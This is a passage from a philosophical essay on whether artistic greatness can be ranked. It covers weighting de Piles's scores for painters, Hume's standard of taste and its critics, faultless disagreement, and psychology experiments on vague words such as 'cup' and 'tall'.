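Another way is to accept a partial order, which ranks only some pairs. The strictest version ranks one artist above another only if the first dominates the second, that is, does at least as well in every dimension and better in at least one. In de Piles's table, Raphael dominates Michelangelo. But this rule leaves many pairs unranked. A painter far better than another in three dimensions and very slightly worse in the fourth would not count as greater. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that "healthier" and similar words leave so many pairs unranked.

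We can also reject condition 1 and use the sizes of the gaps. The simplest rule of this kind is a weighted sum:

overall score = (*a* × composition) + (*b* × drawing) + (*c* × colour) + (*d* × expression)

The weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* show how much each dimension counts. This rule meets conditions 2 to 6 as long as at least two of the weights are above zero. It requires that gaps within each dimension be meaningful, as they are on a scale like Celsius, and that gaps in different dimensions be comparable.

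Infinitely many sets of weights fit the rule, and the meaning of "great" doesn't seem to determine which set is correct. D'Ambrosio and Hedden agree with Broome that comparisons like "healthier than" are often vague. They count such a comparison as definitely true if it holds on every acceptable way of combining the dimensions, much as supervaluationists count a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise.

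### Dimensions on different kinds of scale

Suppose we can count a novelist's books but can only rank novelists by originality. We can't work out from the ranking alone how many extra books would make up for being one place lower in originality. If we label three degrees of originality 1, 2 and 3, from lowest to highest, and add the label to the number of books, one extra book makes up for one place. But the labels 1, 2 and 300 would express the same ranking, and with them it would take 298 extra books to make up for being in the middle rather than at the top.

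Hedden and Nebel think many concepts have this problem (*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, 2024). A person's welfare might depend on pleasure, the satisfaction of her preferences and the contemplation of beauty. Perhaps pleasure has a true zero, like length, while preference satisfaction has no true zero but differences in it can be compared in size, and contemplation of beauty can only be ranked.

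A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya makes the problem look insoluble. She divided the dimensions into groups that cannot be compared with one another, each with its own kind of scale. She kept conditions much like Arrow's and added two more. Tiny changes in the scores must not cause sudden jumps in the overall ranking, and the ranking must stay the same under any relabeling of scores that the scales allow, such as changing 3 to 300 on a scale that only ranks. She proved that one group alone must then determine the whole ranking. The other groups would not count even as tie-breakers, so it is hard to see how they could be dimensions of the concept.

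Three simple remedies are available, but all have drawbacks. We could treat every dimension as only a ranking, but this throws away information and brings back Arrow's problem. We could turn rankings into numbers by counting how many rivals each novelist beats, but then adding a few bad novelists might change how two good ones compare. We could also allow sudden jumps, for example by letting originality decide first and using other qualities only to break ties. The slightest advantage in originality would then outweigh any advantage in the other qualities.

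Hedden and Nebel instead reject the requirement about relabelling. They imagine two people who measure the same boxes, with one person's numbers all double the other's. One may think the boxes are twice as large, or one may have measured in inches and the other in half-inches. The bare numbers are the same either way. A ranking should stay the same when only the units change, but it may need to change when the sizes do. Writing quantities with their units, such as 5 kg instead of 5, lets us tell the two cases apart. We can then see that Khmelnitskaya's requirement also keeps the ranking fixed under some real changes, and there is little reason to accept that for every concept.

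Without this requirement, many rules satisfy the remaining conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that dimensions on different scales can't be combined. But Hedden and Nebel don't say which rule is right for any particular concept, and someone who claims that two extra novels make up for a certain loss of originality still has to defend that claim.

### What de Piles's table can settle

De Piles explained his scale in a passage translated by Shibuya (2020) in *「画家の採点表」を見るドラクロワ*, an article about Delacroix and the table. A score of 20 stands for a perfection whose extent we cannot know. A score of 19 is the highest degree we can know, though nobody has reached it, and 18 is for the painters who came closest. From this we know what the top scores mean, but not whether the step from 6 to 7 equals the step from 17 to 18, or whether a point for drawing is worth a point for colour.

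Rubens scores higher than Caravaggio in composition (18 to 6), drawing (13 to 6), colour (17 to 16) and expression (17 to 0). If the scores are right about who did better in each dimension, and these are the only dimensions, Rubens was the greater painter, whatever the weights and however large the gaps.

Dominance assumes that more of each quality is always better. That would be false of ornament, for example, if a picture can have too much of it. Hedden and Nebel suggest describing such a dimension as closeness to the ideal amount, so that a higher score is always better.

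Raphael and Rubens both have 65 points. Raphael is five points ahead in drawing and one ahead in expression, but five behind in colour and one behind in composition. These differences cancel out when all four qualities are weighted equally. If composition and expression count equally, Raphael comes first when drawing counts for more than colour, and Rubens when it counts for less.

French critics disagreed on this point. The royal academy of painting put drawing first because it associated drawing with reason and colour with the senses (Ginsburgh and Weyers 2002, *De Piles, Drawing and Color*). But De Piles called colour "the soul of painting" and admired Rubens. The tied totals therefore don't show that the two painters were equally great, and someone who believes in parity could instead say they were on a par.

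Changing the way we combine the scores also breaks the tie. *Balance of Painters*, a page from an art book of 1821, mentions an objection that we should multiply a painter's scores instead of adding them. Rubens then gets 67,626 and Raphael 66,096. One advantage of multiplication is that doubling everyone's score for colour would double every product and leave the order unchanged. But it needs a true zero, and it gives strange results for painters with a zero in any column. Caravaggio scores higher than Bellini in composition and colour and the same in drawing and expression, yet both get a product of 0.

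Raphael doesn't dominate Caravaggio, who is four points ahead in colour. But Raphael leads by 11 points in composition, 12 in drawing and 18 in expression, an average of about 13.7. Let *w* be colour's share of the total weight, and suppose that the other three dimensions split the rest equally. Raphael's overall lead is then:

13.7 × (1 − *w*) − 4 × *w*

This falls to zero when *w* is about 0.77, so Caravaggio comes first only if colour has more than 77 per cent of the weight. If we split the rest unequally, the threshold lies between 73 per cent, when the rest all goes to composition, and 82 per cent, when it all goes to expression. Below 73 per cent, Raphael is ahead however we divide the rest.

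De Piles championed colour, but he also wrote that there is no painting if colour does not go with drawing. Ginsburgh and Weyers compared his scores with the number of lines he had given each painter in an earlier book and found no sign that colour counted for more than the other dimensions. They also found that his scores for colour had no detectable influence on the space each painter received in a book by André Félibien, a critic closer to the academy. Lengths of entries are only indirect evidence of what a critic values, but neither man seems to have given colour anywhere near 73 per cent of the weight.

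Michelangelo totals nine points more than Caravaggio, but this ranking is much less secure. If colour gets more than 37 per cent of the weight and the other dimensions share the rest equally, Caravaggio comes out ahead, and a lover of colour might well accept that weighting.

### What the numbers do not show

Raphael's total is more than twice Caravaggio's, but that doesn't mean he was more than twice as great. De Piles described his low scores only as furthest from perfection, so his scale has no true zero.

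A sceptic may also object that the calculation about Raphael and Caravaggio treats the gaps between scores as meaningful, but it doesn't need them to be exact. Giving colour a larger weight has the same effect as making each point for colour worth more. With equal weights, Caravaggio would come first only if each point of his lead in colour were worth more than ten points elsewhere. We can doubt that all of de Piles's steps are equal and still find such a large difference hard to believe.

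No rule for combining scores can correct bad ones. De Piles said he made the table for his own pleasure, and he did not expect others to agree with it. The art historian Thomas Puttfarken, whom Graddy quotes, compared him to a teacher marking pupils' papers and complained that Michelangelo "looks like a total failure". De Piles was not very consistent either. His four scores account for only about 36 per cent of the variation in how much he had written about each painter, although a painter may get a long entry for reasons other than merit. Graddy also cites an analysis in which two underlying factors explained 85 per cent of the variation in the scores, so De Piles may not have been judging four separate qualities. But Graddy (2013) found in *Taste Endures!* that works by his higher-rated painters later brought better returns, which suggests his totals were not arbitrary.

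One way to deal with a doubtful score is to change it and see whether the verdict changes. Many people now admire Caravaggio for the strong feeling in his pictures, so his zero for expression looks like a mistake. Even if we raise it to 18, the same as Raphael's, Caravaggio comes first only if colour gets at least about 66 per cent of the weight. The verdict is less secure if his low scores for composition and drawing are wrong too, and a critic who thinks they are should reject it.

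### Ranking without knowing what is best

We can compare two artists without knowing what the ideal artist would be like. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument about justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), and one of his examples was about art. Learning that the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world would not help us choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. He also pointed out that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is higher than both.

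So we don't need to know which picture is best to rank the others. Knowing it wouldn't be enough either, because two pictures can fall short of the *Mona Lisa* in different ways, and to say which falls further short we would have to weigh those differences, which was the original problem. Also, something similar to the best thing may not be nearly as good. Sen observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either of them to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

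De Piles's table illustrates the first half of the argument. He thought nobody could know the perfection represented by a score of 20, and he tied two painters for first place, but he still placed both above Caravaggio.

Sen also developed a kind of partial order that ranks more pairs than dominance does. It places one painter above another only if every weighting we consider acceptable does so. Critics can therefore rank some pairs without agreeing on exact weights. If they agree only that no dimension should have more than half of the total weight, Raphael ranks above Caravaggio, but Raphael and Titian are unranked, because Titian wins if colour and drawing have half each. If they agree that every dimension should have between 10 and 40 per cent, Raphael ranks above Titian too. Raphael and Rubens are still unranked, as are Michelangelo and Caravaggio.

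### When people dispute the dimensions

The sceptic's best reply is that all these calculations depend on de Piles's choice of four dimensions. Another critic might add originality or the handling of light, and Tolstoy would have added the importance of the subject.

The table contains evidence that a dimension is missing. De Piles gave Leonardo da Vinci and Giulio Romano, a pupil of Raphael, exactly the same scores: 15 for composition, 16 for drawing, 4 for colour and 14 for expression. If those were the only dimensions and the scores were right, the two would have been equally great, which few critics today would accept. When things with the same scores seem to differ overall, Hedden and Nebel suspect that we haven't yet found all the underlying dimensions. They suspect the same when a dimension seems to matter more in one field than in another. A critic who thinks Leonardo was greater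 can therefore ask what Leonardo had that Giulio Romano lacked, and originality is an obvious candidate.

Adding a dimension can end one painter's dominance over another. If we add the handling of light, and Caravaggio did better in it than Rubens, Rubens no longer dominates him. Caravaggio doesn't dominate Rubens either, because Rubens is still ahead in the other four dimensions. The overall verdict may also stay the same, since Rubens leads by 37 points in total. Even if Caravaggio got the maximum of 20 for light and Rubens got 0, light would need nearly twice the weight of each other dimension to put Caravaggio first. Someone who cares above all about light might accept that weight, but would find it harder to defend such extreme scores. Two or three new dimensions that all strongly favoured Caravaggio could reverse the verdict more easily.

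The sceptic can't add whatever dimensions she likes, however, because a quality is a dimension of greatness only if having more of it makes a painter greater when everything else is equal. We can test a proposed dimension by imagining two painters who differ in nothing else. If one was born on a Tuesday and the other on a Wednesday, nobody would think either was greater for it, so the day of birth isn't a dimension. If one was more original, many people would think this made her greater. The test won't settle every case, because critics will disagree about whether, for example, a nobler subject makes a painter greater.

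When such a disagreement persists, we can work out the verdict using each side's list of dimensions and see whether it changes. A critic can always avoid the result by insisting that only colour matters, which would make Caravaggio greater than Raphael. But she must then say that if two painters used colour equally well, neither was greater, even if one drew superbly and the other could hardly draw.

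## What makes one judgement of art better than another

A critic who insists that only colour matters may be consistent, but few people would rely on her when choosing a picture. Sceptics who argue from disagreement overlook such differences between critics. They reason that if the question of Shakespeare's merit had an answer, informed people would have come to agree on it, which they haven't. But if some of these people are worse judges than others, the disagreement may come from their mistakes. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain what makes someone a worse judge, and can't just point to verdicts they dislike.

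### Hume on Milton and Ogilby

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume first set out the sceptic's case. An opinion about a matter of fact can be wrong because it is about something outside the mind, but a feeling of pleasure is not about anything beyond itself. So if a thousand people feel differently about a poem, none of their feelings is false. Looking for the poem's real beauty would then be like looking for the real sweetness of a dish that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

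Hume agreed that beauty depends on feeling, but he thought that nobody consistently applies the sceptic's conclusion that all tastes are equal. People say this only when the things they are comparing seem close to equal. Claiming that John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, was Milton's equal would seem as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume accepted the sceptic's principle only for some close comparisons.

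In his second example, Hume thought it just as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, but many critics now put Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, above Addison. So we can't settle a comparison by noting that one answer seems absurd to us, and Hume needed some way to tell which judges to believe.

### The key and the thong

To explain what makes a good judge, Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

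Hume called the kinsmen's ability delicacy of taste. They would have had it even if nobody had emptied the barrel, but it would have been harder to prove. In criticism, he thought, general rules can serve as proof, as the key did for the kinsmen. If a reader sees no fault in a poem, a better critic can find a principle that the reader already accepts in obvious cases and show that it also applies to this poem, where its effect is fainter. The reader should then conclude that he missed something.

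The key proves that the kinsmen detected leather and iron. As Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular*, it doesn't prove that those tastes make a wine worse. Someone might similarly notice every detail of a poem and still value the wrong ones.

Delicacy is one of five marks of a good judge, and Hume described what goes wrong when each is missing.

| Mark | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | The critic notices only the obvious qualities |
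| Practice | Her verdicts are confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | She admires trivial beauties because she has seen nothing better |
| Freedom from prejudice | She doesn't put herself in the place of the intended audience |
| Good sense | She can't follow the design and reasoning of a complex work |

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of people with all five marks, who he thought were rare. Tolstoy had plenty of practice with Shakespeare and could compare him with Homer. An admirer of Shakespeare might question whether Tolstoy was free from prejudice, since he judged plays written for the London stage by his own theory of what art is for. But Tolstoy could make the same charge against people who had learned at school to admire Shakespeare.

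Hume's standard may not make any verdict true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, he thought that even the worst critic says nothing false when she prefers one work to another, although her feeling is misguided. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that the question about Shakespeare has a true answer, but she would have given up the claim that everyone's answer is equally good.

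### Differences without blame

Hume thought that even good judges would sometimes disagree, because people differ in temperament and grow up in different times and places. A reader might like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some people forgive many faults for one moving line, while others can't. Hume called such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and thought that no standard could decide between them. A critic makes a mistake only if she condemns every kind of writing except her favourite.

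If Hume is right, the first premise of the argument from disagreement is mistaken in two ways. Informed people can disagree because some of them lack the five marks, and there may still be an answer. They can also disagree about Ovid and Horace without either side being at fault, while agreeing that both poets were better than Ogilby. Hume added that scientific and philosophical theories had gone in and out of favour faster than the best poets had, so anyone who thinks disagreement rules out an answer should be at least as sceptical about science.

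People can disagree about which differences in taste are blameless and which are mistakes. Hume told readers to tolerate old customs, such as princesses fetching water from a spring. But he thought a poem was worse if it described vicious behaviour without condemning it, and he criticised even Homer for this. A reader who isn't troubled by Achilles' ferocity could reply that this too is just a difference between one age and another.

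### Whether the standard is circular

The best-known objection to Hume is that he argues in a circle. Windsor quotes the version by the philosopher Peter Kivy, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve.
2. Good critics are the ones who have the five marks.
3. Critics who have the five marks are the ones who approve good works of art.

If this were all, Tolstoy's opponents could call him a bad critic because he disliked Shakespeare, and then use the remaining critics' verdict as evidence that Shakespeare was great.

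We can detect some of the marks of a good judge without knowing which works are good. Good sense and prejudice show up in other parts of life, and a critic's practice and range of comparison depend on what she has read. Delicacy is harder to detect, since it includes responding with pleasure or displeasure to the right qualities. Windsor's solution is to start with works that have pleased people for a very long time in many countries. We can draw general rules from those works, use them to find people with delicate taste, and ask those people about other works. This isn't circular, because we pick the first works without asking who the good judges are.

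This answers the charge of circularity only if lasting popularity is good evidence of merit, which is both a historical and a philosophical question. Windsor admits that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. People often credit the critic Roberto Longhi with reviving his reputation. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who draws attention to a work as long as it wins lasting and general approval. That seems right if later viewers look for themselves, but if they only defer to the critic, their approval adds little evidence of merit beyond his own.

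Kivy also thought that Hume had only moved the problem, because saying that a critic has good sense is partly praise, and that value judgement needs justifying too. Hume's answer was that everyone prefers judges who are sensible and unprejudiced. Windsor doubts that this is true for every kind of art. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people who are too intoxicated to have much good sense. He suggests that Hume should have allowed different standards for different artistic "worlds", each with its own shared responses. This would make it harder to rank Shakespeare against a composer, but not against the author of *King Leir*, who belonged to the same world.

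### Why anyone else should care

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson thought that the real problem with Hume's standard remains even if we can identify the good judges. We still have to explain why someone who isn't one of them, and who is happy with what she likes, should care what they like.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) describes Levinson's view that an artwork is valuable because it can give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, people able to appreciate masterpieces fully. Someone who wants such experiences therefore has a reason to train her taste to be more like theirs. Levinson doesn't think this would make everyone's taste the same, because ideal critics can still have different favourites among works of about equal value.

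van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, describes several objections to theories of this kind. One comes from James Shelley. If pleasure is what matters, the theory explains why it is bad to miss a masterpiece, but not why it is a mistake to overrate a mediocre novel. A reader who loves the novel gets more pleasure from it than the ideal critic does, so it seems that the critic is the one who is missing out.

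Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects that people can lose something by improving their taste. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and doesn't much care for Mozart. An ideal critic offers to help him appreciate everything of value, but Oliver worries that he would lose his attachment to the works that matter most to him. Riggle thinks this worry is reasonable, just as someone might reasonably refuse to leave close friends to meet more impressive people.

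However, Oliver can admit that Mozart was a greater musician than any member of Radiohead and still listen to Radiohead. Van der Berg quotes Susan Wolf making a similar point. The structure, prose and characters of *Middlemarch* help explain why it is a better novel than *The Da Vinci Code*, but we can still ask why it is better *for us* to read it. Even if nobody can answer Levinson's question, it doesn't follow that the two novels are equally good.

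Chicago Review's *Ideas as Aesthetics*, a review of a book by the critic Michael Clune, considers the political charge that telling people to prefer *Madame Bovary* to the television show *The Apprentice* is an act of social domination. The charge is fair if the advice has no rational basis, so it can't be used to show that there is none. To settle that, we need to look at what kind of reasons critics can give.

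### Reasons without rules

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), Frank Sibley argued that no list of plain features can prove that an aesthetic word applies. Plain features are those that anyone with normal eyesight, hearing and intelligence can notice, such as pale colours or curved lines. Applying aesthetic words, such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish", also requires taste. A vase might be delicate because it is pale, thin and gently curved, but another vase that fits the same description might be insipid, so we have to look at it to find out.

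Plain features can still rule out an aesthetic word. If someone tells us that a picture contains only pale pastel colours, we can be fairly sure it isn't garish. Plain features can also count in favour of a word without proving that it applies. Slenderness, for example, usually counts towards delicacy.

If Sibley is right, a critic can't prove that a speech in *King Lear* is moving by listing its metre, vocabulary and length. But she can help someone else hear it. Sibley said that critics do this by pointing to particular details, comparing the work with others, using metaphors, and repeating themselves in different words. The listener then looks or listens again and may notice the quality for himself. Hume had similarly observed that many people have only a faint sense of beauty by themselves but enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

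Readers can test a critic's reasons and find them wrong. This is one difference between criticism and advertising, which a sceptic may treat as the same kind of persuasion because both can change how something seems to us. If a critic says that a speech is moving because its words become simpler as Lear loses everything, a reader can check whether they do, and can reread the speech with those words changed to see whether it loses its force. Sibley's view explains why such reasons fall short of proof, and why someone who has never read the play can't reach a reliable verdict from a description of it.

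### Disagreement without fault

Even after two people have exchanged all their reasons, they may still disagree. Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), discussed cases in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. If Ann thinks Ovid is better than Horace and Ben thinks he isn't, this may seem to be such a case. But a short argument appears to show that no such case is possible:

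1. Ann believes that Ovid is better than Horace, and Ben believes that he isn't.
2. Either Ovid is better than Horace or he isn't.
3. So either Ann or Ben believes something untrue.
4. Anyone who believes something untrue has made a mistake.
5. So either Ann or Ben has made a mistake.

Contextualists avoid the conclusion by saying that Ann and Ben mean different things. Ann means that Ovid is better by her standard, and Ben means that Ovid isn't better by his. Both can then be right, just as Ann can truly say "I'm hungry" while Ben truly says "I'm not". But Ann and Ben seem to disagree about Ovid, which they don't in the hunger case. A contextualist can answer that they disagree about which standard to use, or that their preferences conflict.

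Relativists, including Kölbel, say that Ann and Ben do disagree about a single claim, but the claim is true from one perspective and false from another. They replace line 4 with the principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue from one's *own* perspective. This keeps the disagreement, but makes it harder to see why Ann should argue. If she accepts that Ben's belief is true from his perspective, it isn't obvious what he would gain by changing his mind.

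Neither theory determines how many disagreements are faultless. If any set of likes and dislikes counts as a perspective, someone who prefers Ogilby to Milton is faultless too. Van der Berg describes the extreme version of this idea, in which each person sets their own standard at each moment, and notes that few philosophers of art find it attractive.

A relativist can avoid the extreme by allowing people to be wrong about what their own standards imply. Suppose a man prefers Ogilby because he has read only ten lines of Milton, in a noisy room. He values vivid description and strong rhythm, and he would find more of both in *Paradise Lost* if he read it properly. His judgement is therefore mistaken by his own standards. If the same is true of nearly everyone who ranks Ogilby first, "Milton is better than Ogilby" may be true from the perspective of almost everyone who has read both poets carefully,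 even though "Ovid is better than Horace" is not.

So faultless disagreement, like the difficulty of ranking Mozart and Michelangelo, need not extend to every pair of artists. How far it extends depends on how much careful people's tastes vary, which philosophers can't work out from the meaning of "better".

### Graham's argument from making things

The programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2006), in *How Art Can Be Good*, argued that anyone who denies that there is such a thing as good taste has to give up much more than she expects:

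1. If some art were good, people who liked it would have better taste than people who didn't.
2. Nobody has better taste than anyone else.
3. So no art is good.
4. If no art is good, no artist can be good at making it, and no change can make a painting better.
5. So an artist can't get better at making art, and a blank canvas is as great an achievement as the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel.

Graham rejects line 2 because the conclusion is hard to believe. A relativist will say that line 4 ignores the possibility that a painter can get better by her own standards. In the same way, a confectioner can get better at making liquorice for people who like it, even if nobody's opinion of liquorice is better than anyone else's.

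This reply works for a painter who knows what she wants and is learning how to do it. It works less well when her standards change too. Suppose she admired certain paintings at fifteen and finds them crude at thirty. She thinks she has learned to see better, but a strict relativist can say only that her taste has changed. On this view, if she woke up tomorrow with her old taste, that would be the same kind of change, and she would have no more reason to regret it. Many artists would find this as hard to believe as the conclusion of Graham's blank canvas example.

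Graham defines good art as art that interests its audience particularly well. People have a lot in common, such as a lifelong interest in faces, so what interests them isn't random. He thinks that someone who calls a work good without naming an audience means that it would engage any human being. On this view, being good art is a property of a work, just as being poisonous to humans is a property of a mushroom.

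This definition is doubtful, because a car crash also interests nearly everyone who passes it. Graham doesn't think we could find the best painting by taking a vote, because fame influences most people's judgement so strongly that it would be like looking for north with a magnet next to the compass. He predicts that most visitors would walk past the *Mona Lisa* if it hung among other pictures with a label naming an unknown artist. But his theory is hard to test if we can blame any unwelcome result on fame, so we need ways of reducing the errors that don't depend on which painting we want to win. He suggests looking at a famous picture repeatedly until the effect of its fame wears off, and learning what people liked in other cultures and periods. He expects that people who did this would still differ, but nearly all of them would prefer the Sistine ceiling to a blank canvas.

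### Analogies for and against superior taste

Scott Alexander is much more suspicious of experts. In *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he tries to explain why people who have studied art often dislike what most people find pretty. Taste may be like physics, in which case the experts have discovered something real that others haven't noticed, or like a priesthood's rules of ritual purity, in which case they have learned a complicated system that matters only to people who grew up with it. Priests may agree on how the rules apply to a new food and feel real disgust when someone breaks them, but that gives an outsider no reason to care.

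He also considers whether good taste is trained attention. Some people object to decorative window shutters that are too small to cover the window. Most people never notice, but they might see the point if they thought about it. Other analogies are less flattering. Fashionable people may adopt a style because outsiders haven't copied it yet, then drop it once they have. Grammarians once objected to split infinitives because Latin doesn't have them, and readers then learned to hear them as wrong.

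Alexander ends up closest to a version of the priesthood analogy in which the rules have weak, made-up justifications. He observes that sophisticated people admired ornate Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and would have laughed at it in 1950, and that human nature doesn't change that fast. Architects and artists often hate one another's work, and political quarrels have influenced which styles won. He also mentions hoaxes, such as the poems an Australian magazine published in 1944 by "Ern Malley", whom two writers had invented to make fun of modern verse.

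This evidence is strong against critics who treat the style of their own decade as the only good one. It is weaker against comparisons between works of very different quality, because someone who preferred the International Style in 1950 could still tell a good Beaux-Arts building from a clumsy one. The hoax is also inconclusive, because both hoaxers were practised poets and some readers have argued that the poems are good whatever the hoaxers intended.

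A convention can also make some answers correct. "He goed" is a mistake in standard English even though the rule is arbitrary. If drama is like that, Shakespeare may still have been better than his rival at what both were trying to do, though someone from another tradition might not care. To find out whether taste is more than convention, we need evidence that would look different if critics were discovering qualities in the work than if they were passing on what they had been taught.

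### Five checks on a judge

We can test a judge without having any way to measure greatness.

1. **Consistency.** A judge can repeat her verdicts without looking at her notes, like the critic who sorted Shakespeare's plays twice. Alexander's priests would pass this check easily, since they have learned a stable set of rules.

2. **Fine discrimination.** We can do for other judges what the key did for Sancho's kinsmen. For example, we could pour three glasses, two of them from the same barrel, and ask a taster to find the odd one out. A person who guesses will be right one time in three, but will be right six times in a row only once in 729 attempts. For a critic, we could change a few words in unfamiliar speeches and ask which version is the original. Someone who can't tell the difference shouldn't be confident about small differences in quality. Someone who can may still prefer the wrong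 version.

3. **Blind judging.** We can hide the artist's name, the price and other people's opinions. If a critic's praise disappears with the label, the label was probably the cause. This is difficult with *Hamlet*, which every critic will recognise, but easy with obscure works by famous writers. We shouldn't hide everything, since Hume was right that a critic may need to know what audience a work was for.

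4. **Independence.** Ten critics who had the same teacher may give us little more evidence than one. Agreement counts for more when it comes from people who haven't influenced one another, especially if they belong to different countries or traditions. This is the check that best separates physics from priesthood, because priests of unrelated religions wouldn't be expected to invent the same rules about food. It is also the best test of Tolstoy's theory that admiration for Shakespeare had spread like an epidemic.

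5. **Reasons that others can verify.** Windsor imagines two friends arguing about Caravaggio in the National Gallery in London. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's far hand is too large for its distance from the viewer. The other hadn't noticed, but can look and see that it is. If this keeps happening, he has good evidence that his friend sees more than he does. They may still disagree about how much the hand matters. The same distortion would be no fault in a cubist picture, and Windsor adds that finding it does little to show how good the painting is as a whole.

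Tolstoy did well on the last of these checks when he criticised the construction of *King Lear*, and even Orwell agreed with that criticism. But his verdict on Shakespeare as a writer also depended on the poetry, about which he gave other readers much less to check.

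## What experiments show about how people use vague words

We can test a judge's consistency on things much simpler than a play. Psychologists and philosophers have asked people to apply words such as "cup", "furniture" and "tall", sometimes twice, and compared the answers. These experiments can show whether speakers agree on a word's clear cases, as the main theories of vagueness all assume.

### Cups, furniture and sciences

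In 1973 the linguist William Labov published an experiment in which he showed people drawings of containers and asked them to name each one. Some looked like an ordinary cup, and others were wider or deeper. As the containers got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl", but there was no width at which everyone switched. People started saying "bowl" at a smaller width when Labov asked them to imagine the container full of food. According to an essay by Brett Laybutt, quoted in Improbable Research's *Is it a Mug or Cup?* (2017), Labov used his results to produce a mathematical definition of "cup". For containers of doubtful shape, this definition gives the probability that people will use the word.

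If half the people call a container a cup, we can't tell whether any of them is unsure, because each may have a firm boundary in a slightly different place. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again.

In *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated the task in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about in-between items like bookends, and the same student often gave a different answer in the second session. According to a book quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, students changed their minds 22 per cent of the time about in-between items, but less than 3 per cent of the time about the best examples and the clear non-members. Carelessness alone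 doesn't explain the changes, since they were much more common for in-between items.

The categories weren't all kinds of physical object. The candidates for "science", for example, included chemistry, sociology and advertising.

One explanation psychologists give for this pattern is that people may compare an item with their idea of a typical member and say yes if the two are similar enough. If their sense of the similarity varies a little from day to day, their answer will change for bookends but not for a chair. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data and found that an item's typicality largely predicted how many people said yes. There were some systematic exceptions, partly because people gave misleading typicality ratings to things they didn't know well.

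### Whether a borderline case is like a forgotten fact

Someone who can't remember whether a city is a capital usually knows that she can't, and will say "unsure" every time she is asked. If borderline cases were like this, people would give steadier answers when allowed to say "unsure".

In *The Rumsfeld Effect* (2012), Hampton, Aina and colleagues tested this by asking 32 students to judge 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half of the students could answer only "true" or "false". The others had a third option and were told to choose "true" or "false" only if they were 100 per cent sure. To compare the groups fairly, Hampton and colleagues sorted the second group's answers into "sure it's true" and everything else, and counted how often a student's two answers to a statement fell in the same category. They then did the same for "sure it's false".

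The third option raised consistency from 82 to 90 per cent for statements of general knowledge, but made little difference for statements about categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit (82 per cent without it, 81 per cent with it). Each group had only sixteen students, but Hampton and colleagues ran further experiments, which also covered moral beliefs and personal preferences, and found that the benefit was largely limited to factual knowledge.

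They had predicted the result for categories. Someone who can say "unsure" has to decide where "sure" stops, which may be as hard to do consistently as deciding where "fruit" stops. Philosophers who believe in borderline cases of borderline cases would expect the same result. But it doesn't refute the epistemic view, because Williamson's version predicts such cases too. The result also suggests that an editor who adds a "doubtful" pile to her "great" and "not great" piles shouldn't expect to sort novelists more consistently.

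### The gap between "true" and "false"

In a more direct test, Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and colleagues asked Italian students to name the boundaries of vague words (*On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, 1999). One group gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and their average was about 180 cm. Another group gave the greatest height that makes it false, and their average was 164 cm. The students left similar gaps for other words, including "old" and "long".

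Supervaluationists can explain the gap easily, since a man of 170 cm is tall on some sharpenings and not on others. The result is harder to explain on the view that borderline men are both tall and not tall, since the two ranges should then overlap.

Bonini and colleagues preferred a third explanation, "vagueness-as-ignorance", in which people treat "tall" as if it had a sharp boundary that they can't locate. People keep a safe distance from this boundary because wrongly calling a man tall seems worse than failing to call a tall man tall. To support this explanation, they asked other students about phrases with an exact boundary, such as "at least of average height among 30-year-old Italians". These students also left a gap, between 171 and 150 cm.

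Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found a flaw in the wording. The question asked for the smallest height, but the sentence the students completed would be true with any height at or above which every man is tall. Someone who thinks tallness starts at 170 cm could truthfully write 180, or even 500. They gave the original question to one group of Canadian students and a reworded one to another, asking how short a man can be and still truly count as tall. In each cell of the table, the first number is where "true" starts and the second is where "false" stops.

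| Word | Italian students | Canadian students, original question | Canadian students, new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tall" (cm) | 180 / 164 | 182 / 177 | 167 / 174 |
| "Old" (years) | 77 / 62 | 59 / 52 | 39 / 44 |
| "Long", of a film (minutes) | 165 / 122 | 144 / 124 | 99 / 107 |

With the new question, the gaps disappeared. The overlap for "tall" was statistically significant, and the differences for the other two words were small enough to be due to chance.

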